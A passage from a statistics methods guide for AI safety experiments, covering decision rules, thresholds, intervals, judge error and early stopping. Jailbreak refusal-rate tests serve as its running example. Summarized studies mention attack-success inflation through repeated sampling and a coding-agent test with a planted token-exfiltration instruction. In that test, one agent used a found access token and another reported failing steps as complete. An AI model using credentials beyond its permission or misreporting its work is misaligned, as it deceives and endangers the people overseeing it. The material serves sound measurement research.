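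The crudest rule is a cut-off on the estimate, such as "supported if the refusal rate falls by at least 10 points". It doesn't allow for an inconclusive result and ignores how precise the estimate is. With 50 requests and a standard error of 7 points, a framing that has no effect passes about 8% of the time. With 20 requests, it passes about 18% of the time. A cut-off can still be a sound rule if the researcher fixes the number of requests and works out the error rate. With 50 requests, a cut-off of 11.5 points would be equivalent to requiring the interval to exclude zero.

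A decision rule can also use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The first hypothesis is usually that there is an effect, and the second that the effect is exactly zero. A typical rule counts a value above 10 as support for an effect, a value below 1/10 as support for zero effect, and anything in between as inconclusive. Such a rule can provide evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot.

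To calculate a Bayes factor, the researcher has to say how large the effect would probably be if it existed. One common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. The verdict can depend on the curve's width, so the plan must specify it. For the 20-point fall over 50 requests, standard deviations of 10, 20 and 50 points give Bayes factors of about 8.9, 12.5 and 7.6, and only the second exceeds 10. For the perfect null result, the same widths give Bayes factors of 1.7, 2.8 and 6.7 in favour of no effect, so a researcher who expects very large effects can more easily conclude that there is none.

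The usual Bayes factor also doesn't depend on the smallest effect of interest. A 5-point fall over 3,000 requests would produce overwhelming support for an effect that the researcher considers trivial. A Bayes factor that compares effects inside the band with effects outside it avoids this problem. Lakens makes the more practical argument for equivalence testing that researchers who already use significance tests can adopt it without switching to another statistical philosophy.

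The rules disagree even on simple results. In this table, the Bayes factor uses a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Fall in refusals | 90% interval | Interval excludes zero | Four-verdict rule | Estimate at least 10 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, 50 requests | 8.5 to 31.5 | Supported | Inconclusive | Supported | Supported |
| 0 points, 50 requests | −12.3 to 12.3 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Not supported | Inconclusive |
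| 5 points, 300 requests | 0.2 to 9.8 | Supported | Negligible | Not supported | Inconclusive |
| 20 points, 300 requests | 15.4 to 24.6 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

### Where a threshold can come from

The best basis for a threshold is practical importance. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest result that would change practice or make the researcher pursue the question further. A company that handles millions of requests might care about a 1-point fall in refusals, while a researcher looking for the main reason that a jailbreak works could ignore it. Researchers will choose different thresholds, but if they state their reasons, readers can disagree with the choice.

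Thresholds are harder to set for projections onto a direction, because their units have no practical meaning. In an example from Tomek and colleagues, a drug halves the force of a muscle, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the band at ±0.1. A change inside the band would be too small to explain the weakness. Similarly, a researcher could use steering to find how far the projection must move to lower refusals by 20 points, and set the smallest effect of interest at a third of that distance. If the jailbreak moves the projection by less than this, movement along that direction probably isn't why the jailbreak works.

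Thresholds can also come from earlier data. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication in brain-stimulation research, set its threshold at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the true effect is smaller than this, the odds were at least 2 to 1 against the original study finding it. Lakens gives an example from moral psychology. The original study, with 21 people per condition, found that seeing organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. A replication with 184 people found averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale and, by the same 33% standard, could reject any effect larger than 0.384 points.

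Publication bias makes published effects too large on average, so a threshold based on them may be too high, which would make real effects look negligible. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* reduced this risk by basing its threshold on the lower bound of the lowest confidence interval in a meta-analysis.

When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This reflects what the experiment can do, but it can be a poor definition of what matters. With 50 requests and a standard error of 7.5 points, the band would have to be about ±22 points to give an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true effect were zero. A researcher who adopted that band could call a fall of 15 points negligible only because the experiment was small.

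A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, shows how large a real effect can be. Shalev Merin (2026) set one threshold this way in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a study of Ouro-1.4B, a language model that can pass its activations through the same layers up to four times. Going from one pass to four raised the model's accuracy on 200 published maths problems by 16.5 percentage points. Shalev Merin then measured the gain on variants of other problems, with new names and numbers, and required at least half the original gain, or 8.25 points. The gain was 6.4 points, with an interval of 3.4 to 10.0, and the registered label was UNCLEAR. The result would have counted as supported under a rule that only required the interval to exclude zero.

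This threshold may have been too high. The variants came from a separate set of 100 problems. On the original versions of those problems, accuracy rose only from 10% to 18%, and that 8-point gain would have fallen below the threshold too. A reference effect is more useful if it comes from the same kind of material as the test.

### A threshold calibrated on simulated nulls

A null distribution shows how large a measure can get when the effect is absent. The researcher runs the full analysis on data that cannot contain the effect, such as simulated activations or prompts with shuffled labels, and sets the threshold above the resulting values. Passing this threshold helps rule out noise and known side effects, but doesn't show whether the effect matters. Thresholds for the similarity between directions need a null distribution too.

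Shalev Merin's main experiments show how to do this and what can go wrong. They tested whether a model that answers a + b − c directly first works out a + b, which it never writes. Researchers usually look for such values with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read them from the model's activations. But a probe can miss a value that is present. At the last token of the prompt, a standard probe correctly read a digit copied from the question only 15% to 23% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. When Shalev Merin compared sets of ten prompts that differed only in that digit, a probe read it correctly 92% to 97% of the time. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because every input leaves a trace in the activations, and a probe that seems to read a + b may be combining traces of a and b.

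To separate these possibilities, Shalev Merin wrote pairs of word problems that differed only in whether someone gave or took b stickers. One problem of each pair needs a + b and the other needs a − b. The analysis removes whatever copies of the inputs and the answer can explain, then measures how much of the remaining variation in the activations each value explains. N is the share explained by the needed value, averaged over both kinds of problem. I is the average lead of the needed value over the unneeded one. A general mixture of a and b should make the sum and the difference about equally visible, so I/N should be close to zero. The labels were:

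- FOLLOWS, if the needed value led on both kinds of problem, the interval for I was above zero, and I/N was at least 0.30.
- DOES-NOT-FOLLOW, if the upper end of the interval for I was below 0.10 of N.
- UNCLEAR, for results between these bars.
- UNSCORABLE, if an accuracy gate or positive control failed.

These closely match the four verdicts, except that FOLLOWS requires only the estimate, and not the whole interval, to reach the bar.

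The bar of 0.30 came from 420 simulated cases in which the activations held copies of the inputs and a general mixture of them, but no intermediate value. The largest I/N was 0.19, which Shalev Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up. All 420 cases necessarily fell below a bar set this way, but so did 420 new ones, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.7%. That estimate covers only the kinds of mixing in the simulations, and real models may mix their inputs in other ways.

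An earlier version of the test shows why calibration matters. It compared how accurately probes read the two values and required a lead of 0.05. Ouro scored 0.157, more than three times the threshold. But simulated mixtures with no intermediate value later scored 0.09 on average and up to 0.14, so most of them would probably also have passed.

The earlier version of the test also failed its positive control. It scored only 0.017 on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, when the model was about to write an intermediate value and so must already have computed it. At that point, probes could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99% to 100% accuracy, so their accuracy on the needed value could not be much higher.

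Shalev Merin replaced this version with the one based on variation, and fixed the statistic and its threshold before testing them on new controls. Qwen2.5-7B passed on a different step of the problems, with an I/N of 0.65. The next control, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 78% of its problems, below the required 80%, so it was UNSCORABLE. Mistral-7B replaced a third model that was dropped in a pilot, and passed at 0.48. Shalev Merin chose Mistral after seeing the results of the earlier controls, which weakens the validation a little, but the statistic and threshold were already fixed.

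Ouro scored 0.63 on the new test and 0.57 after a further adjustment for carrying and borrowing, against a threshold of 0.25 from new simulations built for that design. The label was FOLLOWS, but a + b and a − b each explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. The test also cannot distinguish a + b from the finished answer with c added back, because they are the same number. The result shows that there is a trace of the intermediate value, but not that the model computed that value first.

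In another experiment with small models trained from scratch, the simulations set the threshold at 0.35, and 1 of 270 new null cases passed it, at 0.363. In that case the needed value explained only 0.09% of the variation, and dividing by such a small number inflated the ratio. A minimum for that share would have excluded the case, but the plan had none, so Shalev Merin reported that the test had failed its own standard for specificity.

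Shalev Merin tested whether Ouro uses the value by replacing the part of its activations that represents a + b with the same part from another problem. The registered rule compared the effect on the answer with that of two other replacements, one for a − b and one for a random part of the activations. The a + b replacement did no better than the a − b one, so the label was NOT-USED. Later tests on the small models showed that the comparison with a − b could miss values that a model used. Replacing a + b changed the answer as predicted 3.9 percentage points more often than the random replacement did (interval 2.7 to 5.1). This difference was above zero but below the required 10 points, and Shalev Merin now considers the question unresolved.

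The study also lowered a threshold between experiments. In the first experiment on intermediate values, a + b had to be easier to read than the best alternative by 0.15. The margin was 0.118, and the result was labeled UNCLEAR. The second experiment used new problems and a threshold of 0.025, set after the first result, and found a margin of 0.075. Lowering the threshold was legitimate because it happened before the new data were collected. But the second experiment tested a weaker claim, and its result would have failed the original threshold, as Shalev Merin acknowledges.

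### Defending a round number

Many thresholds are round numbers with no stated origin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that it used a conventional small effect because it looked for a substantive basis for its threshold and found none. A convention at least prevents the researcher from choosing the threshold after seeing the result.

Whether a threshold such as 0.8 is reasonable depends on what could pass it. Suppose a plan requires the automated judge to agree with human readers on 80% of responses. If 90% of the responses are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal passes with 90% agreement. The threshold makes more sense if half of the responses are refusals, because that judge would then score 50% and fail.

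A judge that mislabels 20% of refusals and 20% of other responses shrinks every difference in refusal rate between conditions by 40%, so a true fall of 20 points would look like 12. If the judge mislabeled only 5% of each, the same fall would look like 18. A researcher whose smallest effect of interest is 10 points could reasonably decide on this basis that 80% agreement is too low and 95% is enough.

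It also helps to report how far the threshold could move before the verdict changed. Shalev Merin multiplied the largest null value by 1.5 to set the threshold, and calculated that Ouro's FOLLOWS verdict would have held with any multiplier up to about 3.8, so the exact choice mattered little. In a replication elsewhere in the study, a larger version of Ouro averaged 0.79 on a measure that needed 0.80, and the registered rule labelled the result mixed. The difference between 0.79 and 0.80 is unimportant, but the researcher should still apply the rule and report the number so that readers can judge how close it was.

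### Rules with several conditions

A rule may require several conditions at once, for example that a framing lowers refusals under each of three judges. If the hypothesis is true and each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is 0.8³, or 51%. For an 80% chance overall, each condition would need a chance of about 93%. Conditions measured on the same prompts are usually positively correlated, so if each has an 80% chance, the chance of meeting all three is between 51% and 80%.

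In return, requiring every condition to hold keeps false positives low. If the framing has no effect under one judge, that judge's test will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, and the whole rule can't pass unless that test does. The researcher therefore doesn't need to correct further for multiple tests. Two one-sided tests work the same way, since a verdict of "negligible" requires both to pass.

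Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, set a demanding rule of this kind by requiring every hypothesis to hold in all nine combinations of model size and training length. He trained 45 small language models on speech addressed to children, using five random seeds for each combination. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object whose name they don't yet know. Cacioli predicted that the models would instead favour repetition, so that naming an object would make its name more likely to appear again. His main prediction passed easily, with the expected effect in 85% to 100% of cases.

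Another hypothesis was that, in each of nine combinations, the effect would grow with every additional repetition in more than half of 25 cases. Eight combinations passed, and the ninth fell one case short, at 12 of 25 (48%). Cacioli gave all the figures and reported the hypothesis as "partially confirmed", but his rule did not include that verdict, and under it the hypothesis failed.

The rule was also likely to fail if the effect was only moderate. If the true rate is 60% and the 25 cases are independent, a combination falls below 13 about 15% of the time, and nine such combinations all pass only about 22% of the time. In a similar case, Kou and colleagues predicted that adding a sentence about the speaker's intent would restore at least half of the non-literal readings that reasoning had removed, and that a neutral sentence would not. The sentence about intent restored 43% and the neutral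 one little or nothing, and they called the prediction "partly met". A plan can allow for partial success, but researchers have to define it beforehand.

Cacioli used five seeds, which also limited one of his tests, a comparison of two conditions across the seeds. The lowest p-value this test can produce is 1/32, or about .031, when all five seeds agree. They agreed in all nine combinations, but if he had halved the 5% level to correct for even two tests, no result could have passed.

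Correction is necessary when any one of several results would count as success, because three independent tests at the .05 level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction, which divides .05 by the number of tests, but misses fewer real effects. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the largest with .05, and stops at the first that fails. If the p-values are .012, .030 and .040, only .012 passes, because .030 is above .025 and testing stops there.

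Researchers disagree about which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Cacioli made no correction across his hypotheses because each addressed a separate theoretical prediction. That is reasonable if each hypothesis has its own verdict and published sentence, but not if the researcher would present a success on any one of them as support for the same general claim. Kou and colleagues applied Holm's method within each family of models, and on their larger question sets, 47 of 48 shifts towards literal readings of "some" and "or" remained significant.

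Their headline count, in which 30 of 40 models became more literal on "some", "or" or both, used uncorrected intervals. Each model could pass on either word, with a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the predicted direction on each. If reasoning had no effect, about 2 models would have passed by chance. The observed 30 is far above that, but a count of 4 would have been weak evidence of an effect.

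A rule that combines several conditions also needs a verdict for mixed results. Three framings with three possible verdicts each can produce 27 patterns. A plan could call the overall hypothesis supported if all three framings are supported, negligible if all three are negligible, and inconclusive otherwise. But it would then report "inconclusive" even when one framing clearly lowers refusals and the other two clearly don't, which is a useful finding. A researcher who expects the framings to differ should register each as a separate hypothesis and use Holm's method across the three.

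## How many prompts a rule needs

Before sending a model any prompts, a researcher can work out how often a rule will give the wrong verdict. For example, a rule might pass a jailbreak framing if the refusal rate falls by at least 20 percentage points. The researcher sends one set of requests plainly and a separate set with the framing, so the two arms are independent. Suppose the framing has no effect and the model refuses half of the requests in both arms.

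With 10 prompts per arm, the framing passes if the plain arm has at least two more refusals than the framed arm. To find the chance of this, add the refusals in the plain arm to the non-refusals in the framed arm. Each of the 20 responses has a 50% chance of adding to this total, like a coin toss, and the framing passes when the total reaches 12. Twenty tosses give 12 or more heads about 25% of the time. The same calculation works for larger samples:

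| Prompts per arm | Chance of passing if there is no true fall | Chance of passing if the true fall is 20 points | True fall needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 60% | 33 points |
| 30 | 8% | 56% | 29 points |
| 100 | 0.3% | 53% | 25 points |

The last two columns assume refusal rates equally far above and below 50%, such as a fall from 60% to 40%. More prompts make a false pass much rarer, but they don't help the rule detect a true fall of exactly 20 points, because the estimate is about as likely to land below the true value as above it. To detect a 20-point fall reliably, a researcher needs a cut-off below 20 points.

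The error rate also depends on how often the model refuses. If the true refusal rate is 92% in both arms, 10 prompts per arm give a false pass about 10% of the time. Without a pilot, the researcher can safely assume a rate of 50%, which is close to the worst case. If a rule's error rate is too complicated to calculate by hand, the researcher can simulate 10,000 sets of responses at assumed rates, run the frozen analysis script on each set and count the verdicts.

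### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval for a rate p̂ measured on n prompts is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald formula for a confidence interval treats the estimated rate as normally distributed, which works badly for small counts, especially when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, a test of 30 prompts will produce no compliant responses about 21% of the time. The formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the researcher had proved that the model never complies.

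The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 6 refusals out of 10, it runs from 31% to 83%. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For 6 out of 10, it runs from 26% to 88%. It is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually exceeds that.

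An exact upper bound on the compliance rate is easy to calculate when no response complied. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no compliance in 15 prompts is (1 − p)^15. This falls to 5% when p is about 18%, so 0 out of 15 has a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 18%. With the same confidence, a researcher needs 59 prompts without a compliant response to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

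*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared intervals on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions, where the true rates were known. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals that initially treated all rates as equally likely.

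*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for confidence intervals, but mostly discusses tests with thousands of questions, where Wilson and exact intervals give nearly the same result. With a few dozen prompts, a researcher has little reason to use the usual formula, since the other two take a line of code each.

### Using the same requests in both arms

A paired design tests every request with and without the framing. This removes some of the variation caused by some requests being easier to refuse than others. McNemar's test uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If the framing has no effect, each of these is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

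In the role-play example, 12 of the 50 requests changed from refused to not refused and 2 changed the other way. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly about 1.3% of the time (p = .013). If every change goes the same way, five changes give p = .06 and six give p = .03, so the test needs at least six changes to reach the 5% level, however many prompts the experiment has.

McNemar's test only compares the fall with zero, so the four-verdict rule still needs an interval. The earlier interval of 8.5 to 31.5 points relied on the normal approximation. A common small-sample correction adds half a request to the count for each of the four combinations of outcomes, which gives 7.8 to 30.7 points and leaves the verdict inconclusive. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard paired intervals were too narrow in small samples and recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing.

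Pairing helps most when the same requests tend to be easy or hard in both conditions. In Miller's example, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and by the example's own figures pairing cuts the variance by half, not by a third as Miller states. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would therefore take about 730 questions rather than the 969 Miller calculates. In the role-play example, the correlation was only about 0.14, and pairing reduced the standard error from 7.4 to 6.9 points.

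A version of Miller's formula gives the number of prompts needed for each verdict:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² v / δ².

Here v is the variance of the change in outcome from one request to another, and δ is the distance between the true fall and the boundary that the interval must clear. For a 90% interval z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of success z₂ is 0.84. A verdict of "negligible" when the true fall is zero needs a z₂ of 1.28, because the interval must clear a boundary on each side. If 28% of requests change, as in the role-play example, and the smallest effect of interest is 10 points, the results are:

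| True fall | Result wanted | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Interval excludes zero | About 40 |
| 20 points | Supported | About 150 |
| 0 points | Negligible | About 240 |
| 5 points | Negligible | About 690 |

Halving every distance would quadruple these numbers. A researcher who can run only 50 requests can instead solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with a stated probability. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, that effect is about 17 points.

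### Repeated samples and related prompts

Chat models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a researcher can sample 10 responses to each of 20 prompts and get 200 labels. These are worth far fewer than 200 independent observations, because responses to the same prompt tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. With m responses to each of k prompts, the effective number of observations is

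km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the 200 responses carry as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5). This number could not rise above 40 no matter how many times the same 20 prompts were sampled. A researcher who treated the 200 responses as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.3. In a comparison of two arms with different prompts, a test at the 5% level would then give a false positive about 40% of the time.

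The simplest solution is to average the responses to each prompt and analyse the 20 averages. Repeated sampling still helps, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, a second response to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated sampling. In another of Miller's examples, it triples the variance between prompts, because the model always gives whichever answer it gave more than half the time at the original temperature.

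Prompts can also resemble one another, so fifty requests built from five templates may behave more like five observations than fifty. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions in data from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage and nearly doubled on a maths test that asks the same questions in several languages. This correction needs a reasonable number of groups because it compares them with one another. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated samples, it still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

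Some jailbreak studies count an attack as successful if any of its repeated samples succeeds, which changes what the success rate measures. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% rate was based on up to 392 responses per request, and the 31% rate on one.

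They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature and took 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on this model, and the most successful one reached 88%, also counting a request as a success if at least one of about 50 attempts succeeded. The studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from repetition. A plan should therefore state how the responses to each request are combined into one outcome, and use the same number of responses in every arm.

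### Judge error

More prompts make an estimate more precise, but they do not correct a judge's mistakes. Suppose that a model complies with 5% of harmful requests. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90% of the compliant responses, and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will report a compliance rate of

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%.

About half of the responses the judge flags as compliant are false positives, even though it is right about 95% of the time, because there are 19 times as many non-compliant responses as compliant ones.

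If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true rate:

(reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the correction gives 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is risky when the denominator is small. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a denominator of 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by five.

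In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the judge above labels 200 responses, and people have checked it on a separate set of 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant responses. Without the paper's small-sample adjustments, the corrected rate is 5% plus or minus about 7 points. Even if the judge labelled unlimited responses, the margin would be about 5 points. Almost all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so when compliance is rare, people should spend most of their time labelling non-compliant responses.

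A judge that misses most successes creates the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle customer transactions, estimates that its judge caught only about 20% of the known types of defect. If a jailbreak judge with that sensitivity found no compliance in 15 responses, the 18% upper bound would apply only to detectable compliance. Assuming no false positives, the true rate could be as high as 90% (18% divided by 0.2).

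Comparisons between conditions need more care because a judge's error rates may differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge correctly labels 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes on the first model, with rates of 90% and 30% on the second. Jailbreaks may cause similar differences, since some produce garbled responses that common judges mistake for successes.

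*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) looked for this problem in a study of made-up films, cities and scientists. Six models answered questions about them and then received follow-up prompts, some neutral and some insisting on an answer. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim, and Crayton checked a sample of its labels against those of another language model. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. These counts are small, and a test did not establish that the underlying rates differed.

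A check on 300 matched cases was more informative. A prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8) according to the other model's. The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (95% CI 1.3 to 12.8), although the second model can also be wrong. Crayton also used error rates from 48 responses per prompt to correct a different comparison. The corrected effect was 3.2 points, but its interval, −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to use. With so few labelled responses, it is better to hand-label responses to the same requests in both arms and compare those labels directly.

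Even with an accurate judge, a model can have a high attack success rate without doing anything unsafe if the prompts are unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that asked for tips on adult dating apps or how paid adult websites work. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they considered only one a clear violation.

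### Stopping early and adding prompts

Simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed that adding data after a non-significant test raises the false-positive rate. At the 5% level, testing again after doubling the sample raises it to about 8%. Five equally spaced tests raise it to about 14%, and ten to about 19%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their guarantee applies to a number of questions chosen in advance and can fail when the results determine when to stop.

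The researcher can allow for extra looks by planning them. Pocock's method uses the same stricter level at every look, which is 2.9% instead of 5% for a two-sided test with two looks. Under the four-verdict rule, the researcher would use 94% intervals at both looks instead of 90% ones. For the 5% test, the O'Brien-Fleming method uses about 0.5% at the first look and 4.8% at the second. It suits a researcher who expects to need all the prompts but would like to stop early for a very large effect.

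Other methods let the analyst check the results any number of times. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each response, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. An e-process is a running score that measures the evidence against a hypothesis. *CELEUS* (2026) applies such methods to language models and notes that they remain valid whenever the analyst stops.

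A simple e-process for paired requests starts with a score of 1. The researcher multiplies the score by 1.5 each time a request changes from refused to not refused, and by 0.5 each time one changes the other way. If the framing has no effect, the two kinds of change are equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and the researcher can stop as soon as it does. In the role-play example, 12 changes to not refused and 2 the other way give a final score of about 32. Being able to stop early makes the test less sensitive. If every change is from refused to not refused, the score passes 20 after eight changes, while a one-sided test with a fixed sample size reaches the 5% level after five.

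Bayesian methods are also popular for early stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the stopping rule doesn't affect a Bayesian conclusion, because the conclusion depends only on the data and the prior. The false-positive rate can still exceed 5%, since when a simple null hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever exceeds 10 can be as high as 1 in 10. A researcher who wants a particular error rate should simulate the complete stopping rule.

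The same paper distinguishes stopping when the evidence is strong from stopping when the estimate is precise. Stopping for precision seems safer because it does not favour one conclusion, but it needs a suitable interval. With the usual formula for a rate, the interval would have zero width if the first few responses were all refusals, and the experiment would end at once. The researcher should also shuffle the prompts first, because if all the fraud requests come before the weapons requests, stopping early leaves out the weapons requests. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that two runs of the same experiment may stop at different points, so the plan should fix the random order.

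None of these methods can correct for an unplanned extra look at the data. The best option then is to report the first result as it stands and test the new prompts as a separate experiment.

### A rules file for coding agents

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, preprint, November 2026) shows how a preregistered rule deals with small samples. The study tested whether a rules file, a page of instructions that programmers often put in a code repository for AI coding agents, controls what the agents do. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small programs with a 278-word rules file, with a neutral file of similar length, or with no file. There were 20 repositories, but three of the agents had only 12 planned or completed pairs.

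Dhuri deposited the hypotheses, verdict rules and analysis code before the run. A hypothesis was supported if the 95% interval excluded zero in the predicted direction, refuted if the interval lay inside a stated band around zero, and inconclusive otherwise. Each verdict required at least 20 observations. Of the nine main hypotheses, one was partly supported, for one agent's costs. Three were inconclusive, and four received no verdict. Dhuri did not test the ninth because it depended on another hypothesis being supported.

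The primary hypothesis was that the rules file would reduce certain kinds of bug. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the code, but Dhuri read each one without knowing which condition it came from and found that all were false alarms. All 56 pairs therefore tied at zero bugs, and the bootstrap interval ran from 0 to 0. This lies inside the band of ±0.25 bugs, so under a simpler rule the hypothesis would have counted as refuted. Under the plan, an interval of zero width was inconclusive. Because the file can only reduce bugs if there are some to begin with, the plan also required an average of at least half a bug per repository without the file before the hypothesis could be refuted.

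The zeros set a limit on how common the bugs could have been. The agents completed 57 tasks without the file. If these tasks were independent, the upper bound on the rate of buggy tasks would be 5%. But they came from only 20 repositories, and if tasks from the same repository always had the same outcome, the bound would be 14%.

Four hypotheses concerned boundaries that agents should not cross. Dhuri built situations with a forbidden route to a service, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and an untrustworthy software package. The plan called for 20 runs per condition on each boundary, but Gemini CLI's prepaid credit ran out and left 15. All four hypotheses therefore remained undecided under the rule. With no crossings in 15 runs with the file and 15 without it, the interval for the difference was about −20 to 20 percentage points.

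Completing all 20 runs would hardly have helped. Refuting a boundary hypothesis required an interval within 10 points of zero, which would take at least 35 runs per condition even if no agent ever crossed the boundary. With 20 runs, even if agents never crossed with the file, they would have had to cross at least 5 times without it for the results to support an effect of the file. A minimum of 20 observations prevents some hasty verdicts, but researchers still need to calculate which verdicts a sample of that size allows.

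A larger sample could not have fixed another problem, an error in Dhuri's script. A filter was supposed to block forbidden requests only in a separate set of runs. At three of the four boundaries, the script also turned it on in every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Agents in those runs could not cross the boundaries, so Dhuri could only count attempts. OpenCode made all 5 attempts in the 90 runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it.

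Related observations affected two other results. In one, Dhuri predicted that agents would follow the rules less closely as a task went on, and measured this by new checker flags per 100 added lines. This rate rose by 2.18 between the first and third steps. An ordinary bootstrap gave an interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which would have supported the prediction. A bootstrap that resampled whole repositories gave −0.08 to 4.96, which was inconclusive. The plan had specified resampling whole repositories, so Dhuri could not choose between the methods after seeing the results.

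The other result came from hidden tests of whether the programs worked. Dhuri predicted that the rules file would lower the pass rate by no more than 5 points. It fell by 7.7 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 13.4, so the loss was real, but it is unclear whether it exceeded the limit. Almost all of it came from Codex CLI, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Without Codex CLI, the fall was 1.3 points. That agent had applied a rule about preventing repeated requests from taking effect twice where the task didn't require it. It also reported 11 steps as complete when they failed most of the hidden tests, but these steps came from only four repositories, and later steps inherited errors from earlier ones.

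The study's most suggestive result was a secondary one. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode successfully used an access token it had found. It did so in none of the five runs with the file, although the gate blocked one attempt. A test that treated the runs as independent would give p = .008. But both conditions used the same five repositories, and McNemar's test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below .06. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove the effect and plans to test it in another study.

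## Measuring the split-half stability of a direction

A small sample also makes a direction in a model's activations imprecise. If a researcher computes a difference in means from 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, another 80 prompts of the same kind would give a different vector. Split-half stability, the cosine similarity between directions estimated from two separate halves of the prompts, shows how different that vector might be. It can serve as one of the experiment's validity gates.

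The split-half method comes from mental testing, where psychologists correlate people's scores on one half of a test with their scores on the other half. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, and in 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the standard correction for this.

### How to split the prompts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every prompt through the model once and save the activations at the registered layer and token position.
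2. Divide the harmful prompts at random into two equal halves, and do the same with the harmless prompts. Keep all variants of a template in the same half.
3. Compute the difference in means separately in each half.
4. Take the cosine between the two directions, including its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times, and report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the cosines.

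Measuring split-half stability takes little computing time because the model runs only once. The main experiment should use different prompts from those used to estimate the direction.

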